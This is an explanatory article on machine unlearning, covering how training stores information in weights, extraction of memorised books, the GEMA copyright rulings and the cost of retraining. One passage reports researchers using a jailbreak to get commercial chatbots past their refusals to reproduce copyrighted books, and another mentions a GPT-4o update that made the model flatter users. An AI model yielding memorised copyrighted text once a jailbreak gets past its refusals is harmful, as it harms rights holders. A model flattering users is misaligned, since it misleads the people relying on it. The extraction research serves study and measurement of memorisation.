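# Whether training can be undone, and what AI developers can promise about a model's contents

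## How training stores information in weights

Machine unlearning is the branch of machine learning that tries to remove something a trained model has learned. It developed in response to privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data, and researchers began to ask what that right could mean for a model already trained on the data. Since the arrival of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, developers and policymakers have also considered using unlearning to address copyright and safety concerns.

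Developers often need to remove information from a model, either because someone has asked them to erase their personal data or because the model should not be able to help anyone make a chemical or biological weapon. Whether they can honestly say the information is gone depends on how it got into the model.

### Weights and training steps

A language model is a very large formula that takes in text and gives a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its weights are the numbers in the formula that training adjusts, and nobody sets them by hand. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes training as starting from random weights and drawing an example from the data. Training then computes a loss, which measures how far the model's output was from the right answer, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that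 lowers the loss. For a language model, the right answer is the token that came next in the document.

In symbols, one step of the basic method, gradient descent, is

w(t+1) = w(t) − η · ∇L(w(t), x(t))

where w(t) is the full list of weights at step t, x(t) is the batch of examples for that step, L is the loss and η is a small number called the learning rate. The gradient ∇L lists, for every weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. The detail that matters most for unlearning is that the gradient depends on w(t), the weights as they stand when the example arrives. The same document would cause a different change earlier or later in training.

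Developers train a model in stages. Pretraining, the long first stage, uses trillions of tokens of general text and gives the model most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights with a smaller, chosen dataset, such as demonstrations of good answers. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training, and each new stage starts from a checkpoint saved in the previous one.

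K2-Horizon, a family of six models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is a useful example of the scale of training because its developers published nearly everything about how they made it. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), the largest model has 379 billion weights. Its pretraining took 450,000 steps, each using 4,096 sequences of text, or about 33.5 million tokens. The team then trained it on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected data. After that, they trained five specialist versions by trial and error with automatic scoring, merged the five sets of weights into one, and fine-tuned the result on demonstrations. A document used in the first week of pretraining affected the weights that all the later training started from.

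### Why a step cannot be subtracted

Even with good records, a developer cannot undo a document's effect on a model just by looking up the training step that used it and reversing that step. A model with a single weight is enough to show why.

Suppose a weight starts at 0 and each training step moves it halfway towards the current example. (This is the formula above with η = ½ and a loss of ½(w − x)².) If we train on 4 and then on 2, the first step moves the weight from 0 to 2, and the second leaves it there because it already equals the example.

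Training on the 2 alone would have moved the weight from 0 to 1, but removing the 4 by subtracting the first step leaves the weight at 0. The results differ because the second step was zero only as a result of the first. No log contains the missing change of +1, because it never happened.

| Training data | Start | After first example | After second example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, then 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
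| 2 alone | 0 | 1 | |
| 2, then 4 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |

The error is easy to repair when there is only one weight. Each later step halves whatever came before it, so the 4 contributes ¼ × 4 = 1 to the final weight, and 1 is the right amount to subtract. A neural network has no such fixed factor. The effect of a later step on an earlier change depends on the curvature of the loss, a grid of numbers with a row and a column for every weight, and this grid differs at every step. For the largest K2-Horizon model, one such grid would have about 1.4 × 10²³ entries. Known methods can carry a single change forward without writing out the grid, but they require going through every later batch again. The result would still be approximate, so the developer might as well retrain.

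Researchers have tried to undo training directly. *Unrolling SGD* (Thudi, Deza and colleagues, 2021) describes a method called amnesiac machine learning, in which the developer logs every update and, on request, reverses those that involved the unwanted example. For the largest K2-Horizon model, whose weights fill 758 gigabytes, a full log of pretraining would take roughly 340 petabytes. Each entry would also combine thousands of sequences, so reversing it would remove the effect of other people's text as well.

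Thudi and colleagues worked out how much of an example's effect a developer can recover with little computation. They expanded the training formula as a series and found a part that depends only on the initial weights, which is easy to compute and add back. The remaining terms depend on the steps in between, and their method leaves these as error. The natural measure of that error is the distance between the resulting weights and those of a model retrained without the example. In the one-weight model, this distance is 1, the gap between 0 and 1. They then added a penalty during training that keeps the weights from moving far, which reduced the error in tests on small image and film-review classifiers. A developer has to adopt the penalty before training starts, so it cannot help with existing models.

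Training order creates a further difficulty. In the last row of the table, the same two examples in the opposite order give 2.5 instead of 2. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, studied how order affects methods that use only the forget set, the data whose influence the developer wants to end. Such methods are popular because they avoid another pass over the retain set, the data whose influence should stay. They aim to match a never-trained reference model, one that went through the same training without the forget set.

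The simplest of these methods is gradient ascent, which runs the training step with its sign flipped so that the loss on the forget set goes up. In the one-weight model, a flipped step on the 4 moves the weight away from 4 by half the distance between them. The target is 1 for both training orders. Starting from 2 (the order 4, then 2), the first flipped step gives 1, which happens to match the target, and the second gives −0.5. Starting from 2.5, the first gives 1.75 and the second gives 0.625. Each step widens the gap between the two models by half.

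Yu and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear regression with more weights than data. Two models trained on the same datasets in opposite orders diverge exponentially under gradient ascent, so after enough steps they cannot both be close to the reference model. The researchers then fine-tuned language models of 1 to 14 billion weights on the same four datasets, varying only where the forget set came in the sequence, and applied the same unlearning procedure to each. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the log-probability of the unwanted answers about five times as much when the forget set had come first as when it had come last. The proof rules out a general-purpose unlearning method that needs only the finished model and the documents to be forgotten. It does not cover methods that use the retain set or that prepare for unlearning during training.

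Training draws its batches at random, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore count unlearning as successful if it could produce the same models, with the same probabilities, as training without the data. A developer cannot verify this by comparing the weights of an unlearned model with those of a retrained one, because the weights can differ even when unlearning has worked.

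### Going back to a checkpoint

Subtraction does work for the most recent step, because no later step depends on it. In the run "2, then 4", subtracting the final +1.5 gives 1, the correct answer. Restoring a checkpoint undoes training in the same way on a larger scale, but the model loses everything it learned after that checkpoint.

Developers routinely undo training by returning to an earlier checkpoint. During the pretraining of the largest K2-Horizon model, the team did this 40 times, usually after a sudden jump in the loss. The longest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens of training. OpenAI did something similar with a model already in public use. An update to GPT‑4o on 25 April 2025 made the model flatter its users, and the company began to reverse it three days later, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update was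 meant to improve the model's default personality, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and reversing it removed any such improvement along with the flattery.

An unwanted record is seldom so recent. The K2-Horizon team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps but usually kept only one per 5,000 steps in the long run. Suppose a person's record first appeared at step 12,000. The nearest earlier surviving checkpoint would be the one at step 10,000. Going back to it would discard 440,000 of the 450,000 pretraining steps and every later stage, so the team would effectively be retraining the model.

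### No address and no recall

Training is irreversible in three senses. It has no inverse operation, for the reasons above. An item that a model has learned has no specific location in the weights. Developers also cannot recall copies of the weights that other people hold. Solving one of these problems would not solve the other two.

Information in a model's weights has no address, unlike a row in a database, which an administrator can find and delete without affecting the other rows. Models memorise some of their training text, meaning they can reproduce it nearly word for word, but *Guess or Recall?* (2025) summarises evidence that a memorised paragraph has no single location. Many triggers across the model help to produce it, and they overlap with the model's general ability to write.

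The best evidence that reciting memorised text can depend on a small part of a model comes from Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. They traced how individual weights contributed to 64 memorised passages in each of several Pythia models, a family built for research. The contributions were spread through the whole model, with peaks in the lower layers. Yet when they set the most influential weights, a tiny share of the total, to zero, a model with 1 billion weights stopped reciting almost all of the passages, and its loss on ordinary text barely changed. In models up to that size, disabling a single attention head (a component that carries information from one position in the text to another) had the same effect.

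"No address" is too strong if it means that memorisation happens equally everywhere in the model. But a component that serves dozens of unrelated passages looks more like a shared mechanism for reciting than the place where any one passage is stored. Breaking it stops recitation in general, whereas an erasure request calls for removing Susan's paragraph and leaving Carlos's alone. Eichin and colleagues also caution that they studied only word-for-word memorisation in fairly small models and that the side effects of their intervention remain unclear.

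A developer could try to decide in advance where a model will store memorised text. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) includes a test of one direct approach, gradient masking, in which repeated text can change only a reserved group of neurons and all other text can change only the rest. The resulting model performed worse than an ordinary one even before any neurons were removed. Removing the reserved neurons then hurt its performance on new text, and the damage was greater the longer the model had trained. Other abilities had come to depend on the neurons that were supposed to hold only memorised text.

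A developer can't recall copies of a model's weights that other people have downloaded. The K2-Horizon team, for example, has released 380 checkpoints as open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download them. If the team retrained without a particular document, the copies people had already downloaded would not change. Developers who don't release their weights still have to account for their own old checkpoints and backups.

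### Removal and suppression

Nobody can simply delete an item from a model's weights, so "unlearning" may mean either of two things, which *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) calls removal and suppression. Removal ends the influence of given training data on the weights. The most reliable way to do this is to delete the data from the training set and train a new model. Suppression stops given content from appearing in outputs, whether or not the weights still encode it. A developer can suppress content by training the model further to avoid it, or by placing a filter between the model and the user.

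Suppressing information does not remove it from the model, because a filter leaves the weights unchanged. Suppression can even work against removal, since a filter that blocks a particular phone number may need to store that number.

Removing content from a model's training data does not necessarily stop the model from producing similar content. Cooper and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training set contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, so retraining would have had none to remove. CommonCanvas still produces a recognisable Mickey Mouse when asked, because its training set included openly licensed photographs in which the character appeared. Similarly, if a developer retrains a model without one person's records but keeps those of many similar people, a user who enters that person's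 address and age may still get a good guess about their health.

### Observed and latent information

In the Mickey Mouse case, the information survived in other documents, but a model can also produce information that was never in any document. Cooper and colleagues call information observed if training presents it to the model explicitly, as with the sentence "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567". They call it latent if no document states it but the model can derive it from patterns across its training data. If one document mentions that Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday, and another that Susan lives in Philadelphia, a model may say that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. This could be wrong, since Carlos might join by video. A developer can search a dataset for a phone number and delete it, but can't find latent information by searching for a sentence that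 states it.

A model can learn a fact that none of its training documents state. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports fine-tuning a language model only on distances between an unnamed city and known cities. Afterwards the model could state that the city was Paris and use that fact to answer further questions, without writing out any reasoning. The paper raises this as a problem for censoring training data, because a developer might delete every explicit mention of something dangerous and still leave enough hints for a model to reconstruct it. That reconstruction may be harder than identifying Paris, since a few distances determine a city exactly, while hints about a weapon scattered over the web may be much thinner.

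Unlike the problem facing the developer with the dangerous model, the person's erasure request concerns identifiable records. Finding them all is hard, because training sets are not organised by person, and someone has to decide whether to count a family photograph, or one in which the person stands in the background. But once the records are listed, training without them ensures that they do not influence the weights. Cooper and colleagues suggest that if the complaint was that the developer never had consent to use the data, removing it may be enough, even if the model can still infer things about the person from data that others agreed to share.

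Hazardous knowledge is a capability, and a model can assemble it from many sources. A few items, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, are discrete enough to delete, but most are not. Cooper and colleagues point out that a high-school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and few people would want a model without any high-school chemistry. The developer therefore has no obvious forget set. The developer also worries more about what the model can do than about what influenced its weights. If the model cannot help a poisoner, it hardly matters that a chemistry textbook influenced it, and if a carefully retrained model can still work out the recipe, the retraining has failed. Although the person asks what went into the weights, the developer has to answer for what the model might output, including when a user's prompt supplies the missing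 piece.

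## Does a model contain its training data?

A model can store data from some of the documents it was trained on, although developers often say that it stores patterns, not data. Deleting a person's records from the training set may therefore not satisfy an erasure request, because the model may still contain some of that data.

Companies make the same argument in copyright cases. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) describes lawsuits in which authors call language models giant copy machines and companies reply that the weights hold only statistical correlations. The researchers measured how much of 200 books various models had memorised and found that neither side is right in general. A model can hold one book almost word for word and almost nothing of another, even though it trained on both.

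### How researchers measure extraction

Researchers can't look up a memorised paragraph in the weights, so they try to extract it, which means getting the model to write it out. They split a known passage in two, give the model the first part as a prompt and see whether it continues with the second.

In the simplest version of the test, the model always picks the most probable next token, and its continuation either matches the original or doesn't. But a chatbot usually picks at random among the more probable tokens, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Cooper and colleagues therefore calculated how likely a model was to produce the exact continuation, using the formula

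p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability that the model assigns to the first token of the true continuation, given the prompt. The next factor, p₂, is the probability it assigns to the second token, given the prompt and the first token, and so on for all 50 tokens. Researchers with access to the weights can find p without generating any text, because running the model once over the passage gives all 50 probabilities.

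Suppose a continuation were three tokens long, and the model gave them probabilities of 90%, 80% and 50%. The probability of all three would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, so the model would write the exact phrase about 36 times in 100. If the continuation were 50 tokens long and each token had a probability of 90%, the model would write it exactly only about 5 times in 1,000.

| Probability of each token | Probability of all 50 tokens | Average attempts per exact match |
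|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60.5% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 194 |
| 87.1% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 50% | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ % | 1.1 quadrillion |

Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%. Even a p of 0.1% requires the model to give the right token a probability of about 87% on average, 50 times in a row. Ordinary prose leaves many possible next words, so a model that had learned only how English works would almost never reach that average.

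The researchers checked this by testing Llama models, an open-weight family from Meta, on books published after the models' training data ended, which the models could not have memorised. In one novel, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations passed the threshold. Of the other passages, about 62,000 in all, the most likely had odds of roughly 1 in 10 quadrillion.

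As a second check, the researchers tried to extract Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* from Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books. They found only four short passages, all famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, that Phi 4 had probably learned from websites. Extraction is therefore good evidence that a model memorised the words, but not that it learned them from a particular document.

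### How much the results vary

To test a whole book, Cooper and colleagues took a 100-token passage, used the first half as the prompt and the second half as the target, then moved forward ten characters and did it again. *The Great Gatsby* gave about 27,000 overlapping passages. They repeated this for 14 open-weight models and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They picked half the books at random and chose the rest deliberately, including popular titles and books by authors who were suing Meta, so we can't infer from the results what share of all books a model has memorised.

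Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. Even Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights and memorised more than any other model in the study, could reproduce only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3. But it had memorised essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. The 0.6% average is accurate, but it doesn't show a publisher how much of a particular book the model memorised.

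The next table compares *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. It shows the share of each book that falls within continuations the model would produce with at least the stated probability. All three models were trained on Books3, which contains both novels.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
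| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Larger models usually memorise more, but models of similar size can differ widely. At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B. Newer Llama models had typically memorised more of a given book than older ones of the same size. Cooper and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends heavily on developers' training choices, such as whether they remove duplicate copies of a text beforehand.

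The researchers also got Llama 3.1 70B to produce nearly all of *Harry Potter*, starting with only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D". They did this to answer a objection a defendant could raise, that nobody would read a book by supplying half of it to get the other half. They fed the model's own output back to it, 50 tokens at a time. Instead of sampling at random, they used beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and settles on the most probable, so the same prompt always gives the same text. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, and their program then inserted the next chapter heading. The result was a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1, and most of the differences were in formatting. Cooper and colleagues call this an extreme case, and the method would not produce near-exact copies of most of the books they tested.

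Commercial chatbots are harder to test, because outsiders cannot see their weights and the companies train them to refuse some requests. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes an attempt on four commercial models from 2025. The researchers gave each model a short phrase from the beginning of a book and asked it to continue. If the answer was close enough to the original, they repeatedly asked for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals.

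Extraction sometimes failed, and the researchers chose the settings that produced the most text from each model, so an ordinary user would probably get less. But a jailbreak changes only the prompt, so if it brings out a long passage that the user did not supply, the passage was already in the weights and the earlier refusal only suppressed it.

### The argument from size

The best argument that a model contains "patterns, not data" is that it is much too small to hold its training data. Suno made this argument before a regional court in Munich in GEMA v Suno (LG München I, 2026), a case about its AI music generator. The company said the model's weights were too small to store even 1% of the training data.

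The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens, which is 60 terabytes of text at roughly four bytes per token. Its weights take up 758 gigabytes, about 1.3% as much space. Compression can shrink text considerably, but not eightyfold without losing most of the wording, so whatever the model keeps from most documents must be much more condensed than a copy.

This shows that a model can't contain all its training data word for word, but not that any particular item is missing. The K2-Horizon weights take up about 2.8 million times as much space as *The Great Gatsby*, which has 270,870 characters. The court made the same point, noting that GEMA had never claimed that the model held all of Suno's training data, only that it held six songs.

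Suno also asked why its model would have stored those six songs in particular. The court did not require GEMA to explain this, but a plausible reason is that the songs appeared many times in the training data. Researchers suspect that models memorise repeated material, and hits and famous books appear online in many copies. Suno itself said that its training data could include several variations of the same work.

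A developer can therefore truthfully say that its model is not an archive of its training set. But to tell an author that the model does not contain her book, the developer would need evidence about that book specifically.

### What the courts decided

GEMA, the German society that manages music rights for composers, songwriters and publishers, has won two cases before the Munich court, the first against OpenAI. According to SUISA's *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025), GEMA showed that very simple prompts could make ChatGPT write out the complete lyrics of well-known songs, such as Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* reports that the court ruled on 11 November 2025 that storing the lyrics in the model's weights and reproducing them in its answers were both unlawful.

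EU law allows people to copy works for text and data mining, which is automated analysis to find information such as patterns and trends. The Munich court refused to extend this exception to copies inside a model. According to PwC's *LG München*, the court reasoned that the exception assumes an analysis that takes only information from a work and so does not threaten the author's income. It found that a copy that stays in the model does threaten that income, and that the risk of memorisation comes entirely from the developer.

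The Suno judgment of 31 July 2026 discusses the technology in more detail. Suno had trained on millions of complete recordings, including the six songs. GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the original lyrics of each song with its title and genre, but nothing about its melody or harmony. The resulting music closely resembled the originals. GEMA repeated each song's prompt between 4 times (for "Mambo No. 5") and 176 times (for "Atemlos durch die Nacht") and submitted one result per song.

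Suno argued that GEMA had provoked the results, because lyrics dictate much of a song's rhythm and melodic shape. LG München I disagreed: lyrics affect which syllables are stressed, but a composer can set the same words as a slow ballad or a fast dance track, with different notes. Repeating a prompt also doesn't steer the model towards a particular song, because the input, weights and probabilities stay the same each time. The judges ruled out chance because the songs were long and complex and the matches were extensive. Suno had offered no other plausible explanation.

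The reasoning is sound, but the evidence is less rigorous than in the book study. The judges compared the songs by ear and from written scores, and a recognisable tune is more likely to be matched by chance than 50 exact tokens. GEMA also chose the clearest example from many attempts. Entering lyrics from songs released after Suno's training would provide a control, showing how often the music matched by chance. Even so, close matches across all six songs would be very hard to explain without memorisation.

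The court then had to decide whether a memorised song legally counts as a copy. Suno argued that its weights contained only mathematical patterns, and that no "parameter player" existed that could turn them back into music. The court replied that EU law covers copies in any form. An MP3 file is a copy of a song even though it discards sound that people can't hear, and some JPEG files are copies even though they scatter the information about a picture throughout the file. No separate player was needed, because anyone could hear the songs by using Suno's own music generator. The court added that a copy would exist even if only someone with full access to the weights could extract it.

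The comparison with an MP3 works well for what the weights encode, but less well for how easily anyone can retrieve it. Software plays an MP3 correctly every time, whereas GEMA entered one of its prompts 176 times. The court rejected GEMA's claim that Suno had made the songs available at times of the user's choosing, because a user might need so many attempts. It instead found against Suno under a broader right of communication to the public. Llama's *Harry Potter* fits the comparison better, because the same six-token prompt produces the book every time.

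If the weights are a copy, a filter on prompts or outputs does not solve the developer's legal problem. Suno told the court that it had introduced a filter to block copyrighted lyrics, but the order forbids storing the songs in a model's weights in Germany, whether or not anyone can retrieve them. The court also held that if developers cannot technically prevent memorisation, the text-mining exception does not cover training on copyrighted works at all. They would then need licences. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini chatbot. A filter could help with that kind of liability, which depends on outputs.

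The High Court in London took the opposite view of a model's contents in November 2025, when it ruled on a lawsuit by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. The court held that the model was not an "infringing copy" because it did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) describes the Suno ruling as directly contradicting this one.

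The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the courts heard different claims. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because Stability AI had copied pictures to make it, not that the weights contained Getty's pictures. GEMA argued that the weights contained six particular songs, and it had recordings to support this. Since memorisation varies so much between models and works, both courts could be right about the facts before them.

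None of these rulings is settled. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI case was under appeal in August 2026, and the Suno judgment was not yet final when *KI-Urteil* (2026) reported it. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Cooper and colleagues note that US courts had so far not been receptive to the argument that a model is a derivative of the works it trained on. Whether weights count as personal data is a separate question under privacy law.

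### When extraction fails

A failed attempt to extract a text from a model may mean only that the prompt was too short. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. A developer who had tried only the short prompts would have concluded that the model did not contain most of the novel.

A passage with a p of 0.1% should appear about once in 1,000 random samples, but beam search can often produce a nearly identical version on the first try. The main test also fails a continuation if even one token differs. Cooper and colleagues set the 0.1% threshold well above anything they saw for unfamiliar text, so they treat their figures as a lower bound on memorisation.

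People who test a chatbot from outside usually can't calculate the probability that it will produce a particular text, so they have to count how often it does. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of revealing someone's address in response to a certain prompt. All of the first 100 attempts would fail 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A tester would need about 300 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the probability is below 1%, and the result would apply only to that prompt and that version of the system. With millions of users, a probability well below 1% could still expose the address many times.

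Repeated failure to extract a passage is some evidence that a model can't reproduce it, if the same test succeeds on other passages. With long prompts, Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce most of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but it failed on one stretch of about 45,000 characters at every prompt length up to 800 tokens. It is reasonable to conclude that the model can't recite that stretch when given the text before it. A developer with results like these could say "we could not get the model to reproduce this text", as long as it also said how it had tried. That statement would be useful to someone worried that a chatbot will print a private letter word for word.

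A model's failure to reproduce a person's data would not justify telling them that the data is gone. Llama 3.1 70B was trained on *Sandman Slim* and can reproduce almost none of it, but the novel still contributed to the training steps that produced the weights. Researchers have other tests, called membership inference, for whether a document was in the training set. A model may also have learned the facts in a letter without its wording, so it could reveal a diagnosis in different words.

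Extraction tests are even less useful to a developer who wants to remove hazardous knowledge, because someone trying to make a toxin needs instructions that work, whether or not the wording matches a textbook.

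## Retraining without the data, and what it costs

Extraction tests can't prove that a record has left no trace in a model. A developer who wants to promise this has to rely on how it trained the model. The simplest way is to delete the record from the training data and train a new model from random weights.

Researchers treat retraining as the standard for removal because a record that was never used in a training step can't have influenced the weights, and this reasoning needs no test. Bourtoule and colleagues say an advantage is that people without a technical background can follow it.

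But retraining works only if the developer deletes every copy of the record. If Susan's address appears on three websites and the developer deletes one page, the new model still trains on the other two. The developer must also redo fine-tuning and every other stage after pretraining, without reusing text that an older model generated after training on the record. Methods that meet these conditions count as exact unlearning, even if they repeat only part of the training.

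### What a training run costs

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, rarely publish the cost of a single run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. That figure includes pretraining and later training stages, but not the roughly $4.5 billion spent on computing for experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released.

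The smaller number applies to retraining, because a developer repeating a run already knows which design works. Final runs also used a minority of research computing at two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai.

More recent company figures are larger but less specific. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of this went to serving customers. The company spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). These totals cover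 everything from failed experiments to answering customers' questions, so they don't show what any one model cost.

The best public figures for the cost of a single training run are estimates. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, puts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database as of July 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. This estimate covers energy and a share of the hardware cost. Epoch AI (2026) finds that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year, partly because runs are getting longer. In 2024, when costs were growing more slowly, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues predicted in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* that training the largest models would cost over $1 billion by 2027.

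Companies seldom publish how long a frontier training run takes, but smaller projects do so more often. For *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens in three days, using 512 Nvidia H100 chips. That run would cost between $55,000 and $111,000 at the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip per hour that Denain and Wu assume for a similar chip. A developer might repeat such a run for one important request, but is unlikely to do so for each of a thousand requests.

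### Splitting the data into shards

Bourtoule and colleagues designed a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) that makes it possible to retrain only part of a system. The developer has to set it up before training:

1. Divide the training examples at random into groups called shards, with each example in only one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, without passing any updates between the models.
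3. To answer a question, run all the models and take a majority vote or average their probabilities.

When someone asks to have their record erased, the developer deletes it from the shard that contains it and retrains that shard's model. The other models were not trained on it, so they don't need retraining. The rule for combining the models' answers should not depend on the training data, or the developer might have to retrain that too.

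With 20 shards, one request means retraining one model on a twentieth of the data. Suppose 20 requests arrive together, each for one example in a random shard. Any given shard has a (19/20)²⁰, or about 36%, chance of receiving none of them, so on average the models for 12.8 of the 20 shards need retraining. Sixty requests, or three per shard, would affect about 19 of the 20, which is why Bourtoule and colleagues found savings only when there were fewer than about three requests per shard.

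They argue that this is often enough, because evidence from practice suggests that people ask to remove only about one item in a million. But the number of affected shards depends on the number of requests, however large the dataset is. For a dataset of a billion documents, one in a million is 1,000 requests, which would almost certainly reach all 20 shards. More shards would help, but each model would then have less data to learn from.

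The loss of accuracy can be severe. Bourtoule and colleagues first tested two simple tasks using 20 shards. Retraining was 4.63 times faster for 8 requests when the task was classifying shopping records, and 2.45 times faster for 18 requests when it was recognising house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, retraining for 39 requests was only 1.36 times faster, and the rate at which the system's top five guesses included the right category fell by 19.45 percentage points. Language modelling is also a complex task, so a similar loss seems likely. The developer would also have to run 20 models to answer each question.

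Starting every model from the same pretrained weights reduces the loss of accuracy. When the researchers pretrained on ImageNet and divided only a second, smaller image collection into ten shards, top-five accuracy fell by less than one point. But only images in the second collection can be removed with little retraining, because an image used in pretraining has influenced all ten models.

SISA also saves checkpoints within each shard. The developer divides the shard into slices, trains on the first and saves the weights, then trains on the first two and saves again, and so on. With four slices, the stages process one, two, three and four slices of data, ten in total. Deleting a record from the last slice means repeating only the last stage, which is four-tenths of the work, while deleting one from the first slice means repeating everything. The average across the four slices is 75% of the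 work. With many slices it approaches two-thirds, so slicing alone saves at most a third of the work, on average, for a random request.

### Rewinding and replaying training

A developer with a single model can also return to a checkpoint saved before the record appeared and rerun the rest of the training without it. If training goes through the data once, in random order, the record is equally likely to appear anywhere, so the developer reruns half the training on average.

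When a developer removes several records, the position of the earliest one determines how much of the training run it has to repeat. Nine records at random positions divide a run into ten stretches of equal average length, so on average the first record appears a tenth of the way through and the developer has to repeat 90% of the run. For k records, the average fraction repeated is k/(k + 1).

| Records to remove | Shards to retrain (of 20) | Training repeated with shards | Training repeated with rewinding |
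|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5% | 50% |
| 9 | 7.4 | 37% | 90% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% | 95% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% | 98% |

Rewinding saves less than sharding, but it produces one model that has learned from all the remaining data.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the developer has a checkpoint from just before the earliest record and that each record appears only once. Developers often keep only a fraction of their checkpoints, and a web page with nine copies requires as much retraining as nine separate requests. If the model goes through all its data twice, every record appears somewhere in the first half of the run, so the developer must repeat 75% of the run on average to remove one record, up from 50%. The developer also has to redo all fine-tuning after changing the pretrained model.

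Removing a record takes much less computation if it appeared only in fine-tuning. The developer can go back to the pretrained model and repeat only the fine-tuning, which may take less than an hour for a small model. A company could therefore hold back the data most likely to attract erasure requests, such as customers' emails, until fine-tuning. Bourtoule and colleagues similarly suggest grouping the data of people who are more likely to request erasure into the same shards. They caution that this could make a model less fair, since people who face bias may be especially likely to request erasure.

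Two training runs on the same data normally end with different weights, but *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes how to make a rerun exactly repeatable. During the original training, the developer logs which examples went into each small batch, the learning rate, and the seed that set the random choices. To remove records, the developer deletes them from a copy of the dataset and retrains from an earlier checkpoint, following the log. A dummy example that adds nothing to the loss replaces each removed record, so every other example keeps its original position.

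Abdullah X tested this on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights by removing 1,013 of 20,256 examples. He compared the result with a separate run of the same training that had those examples switched off. All the weights matched exactly, as did the running averages that the training method uses to calculate its next step. The log took up 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for one checkpoint, because it contains only the instructions for each step and not every weight change, which amnesiac machine learning needs to log.

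The method makes the result of removal precise, but it can still require a lot of computation. The replay took almost as long as the original run, 3,136 seconds compared with 3,183, because one of the removed examples had appeared near the beginning.

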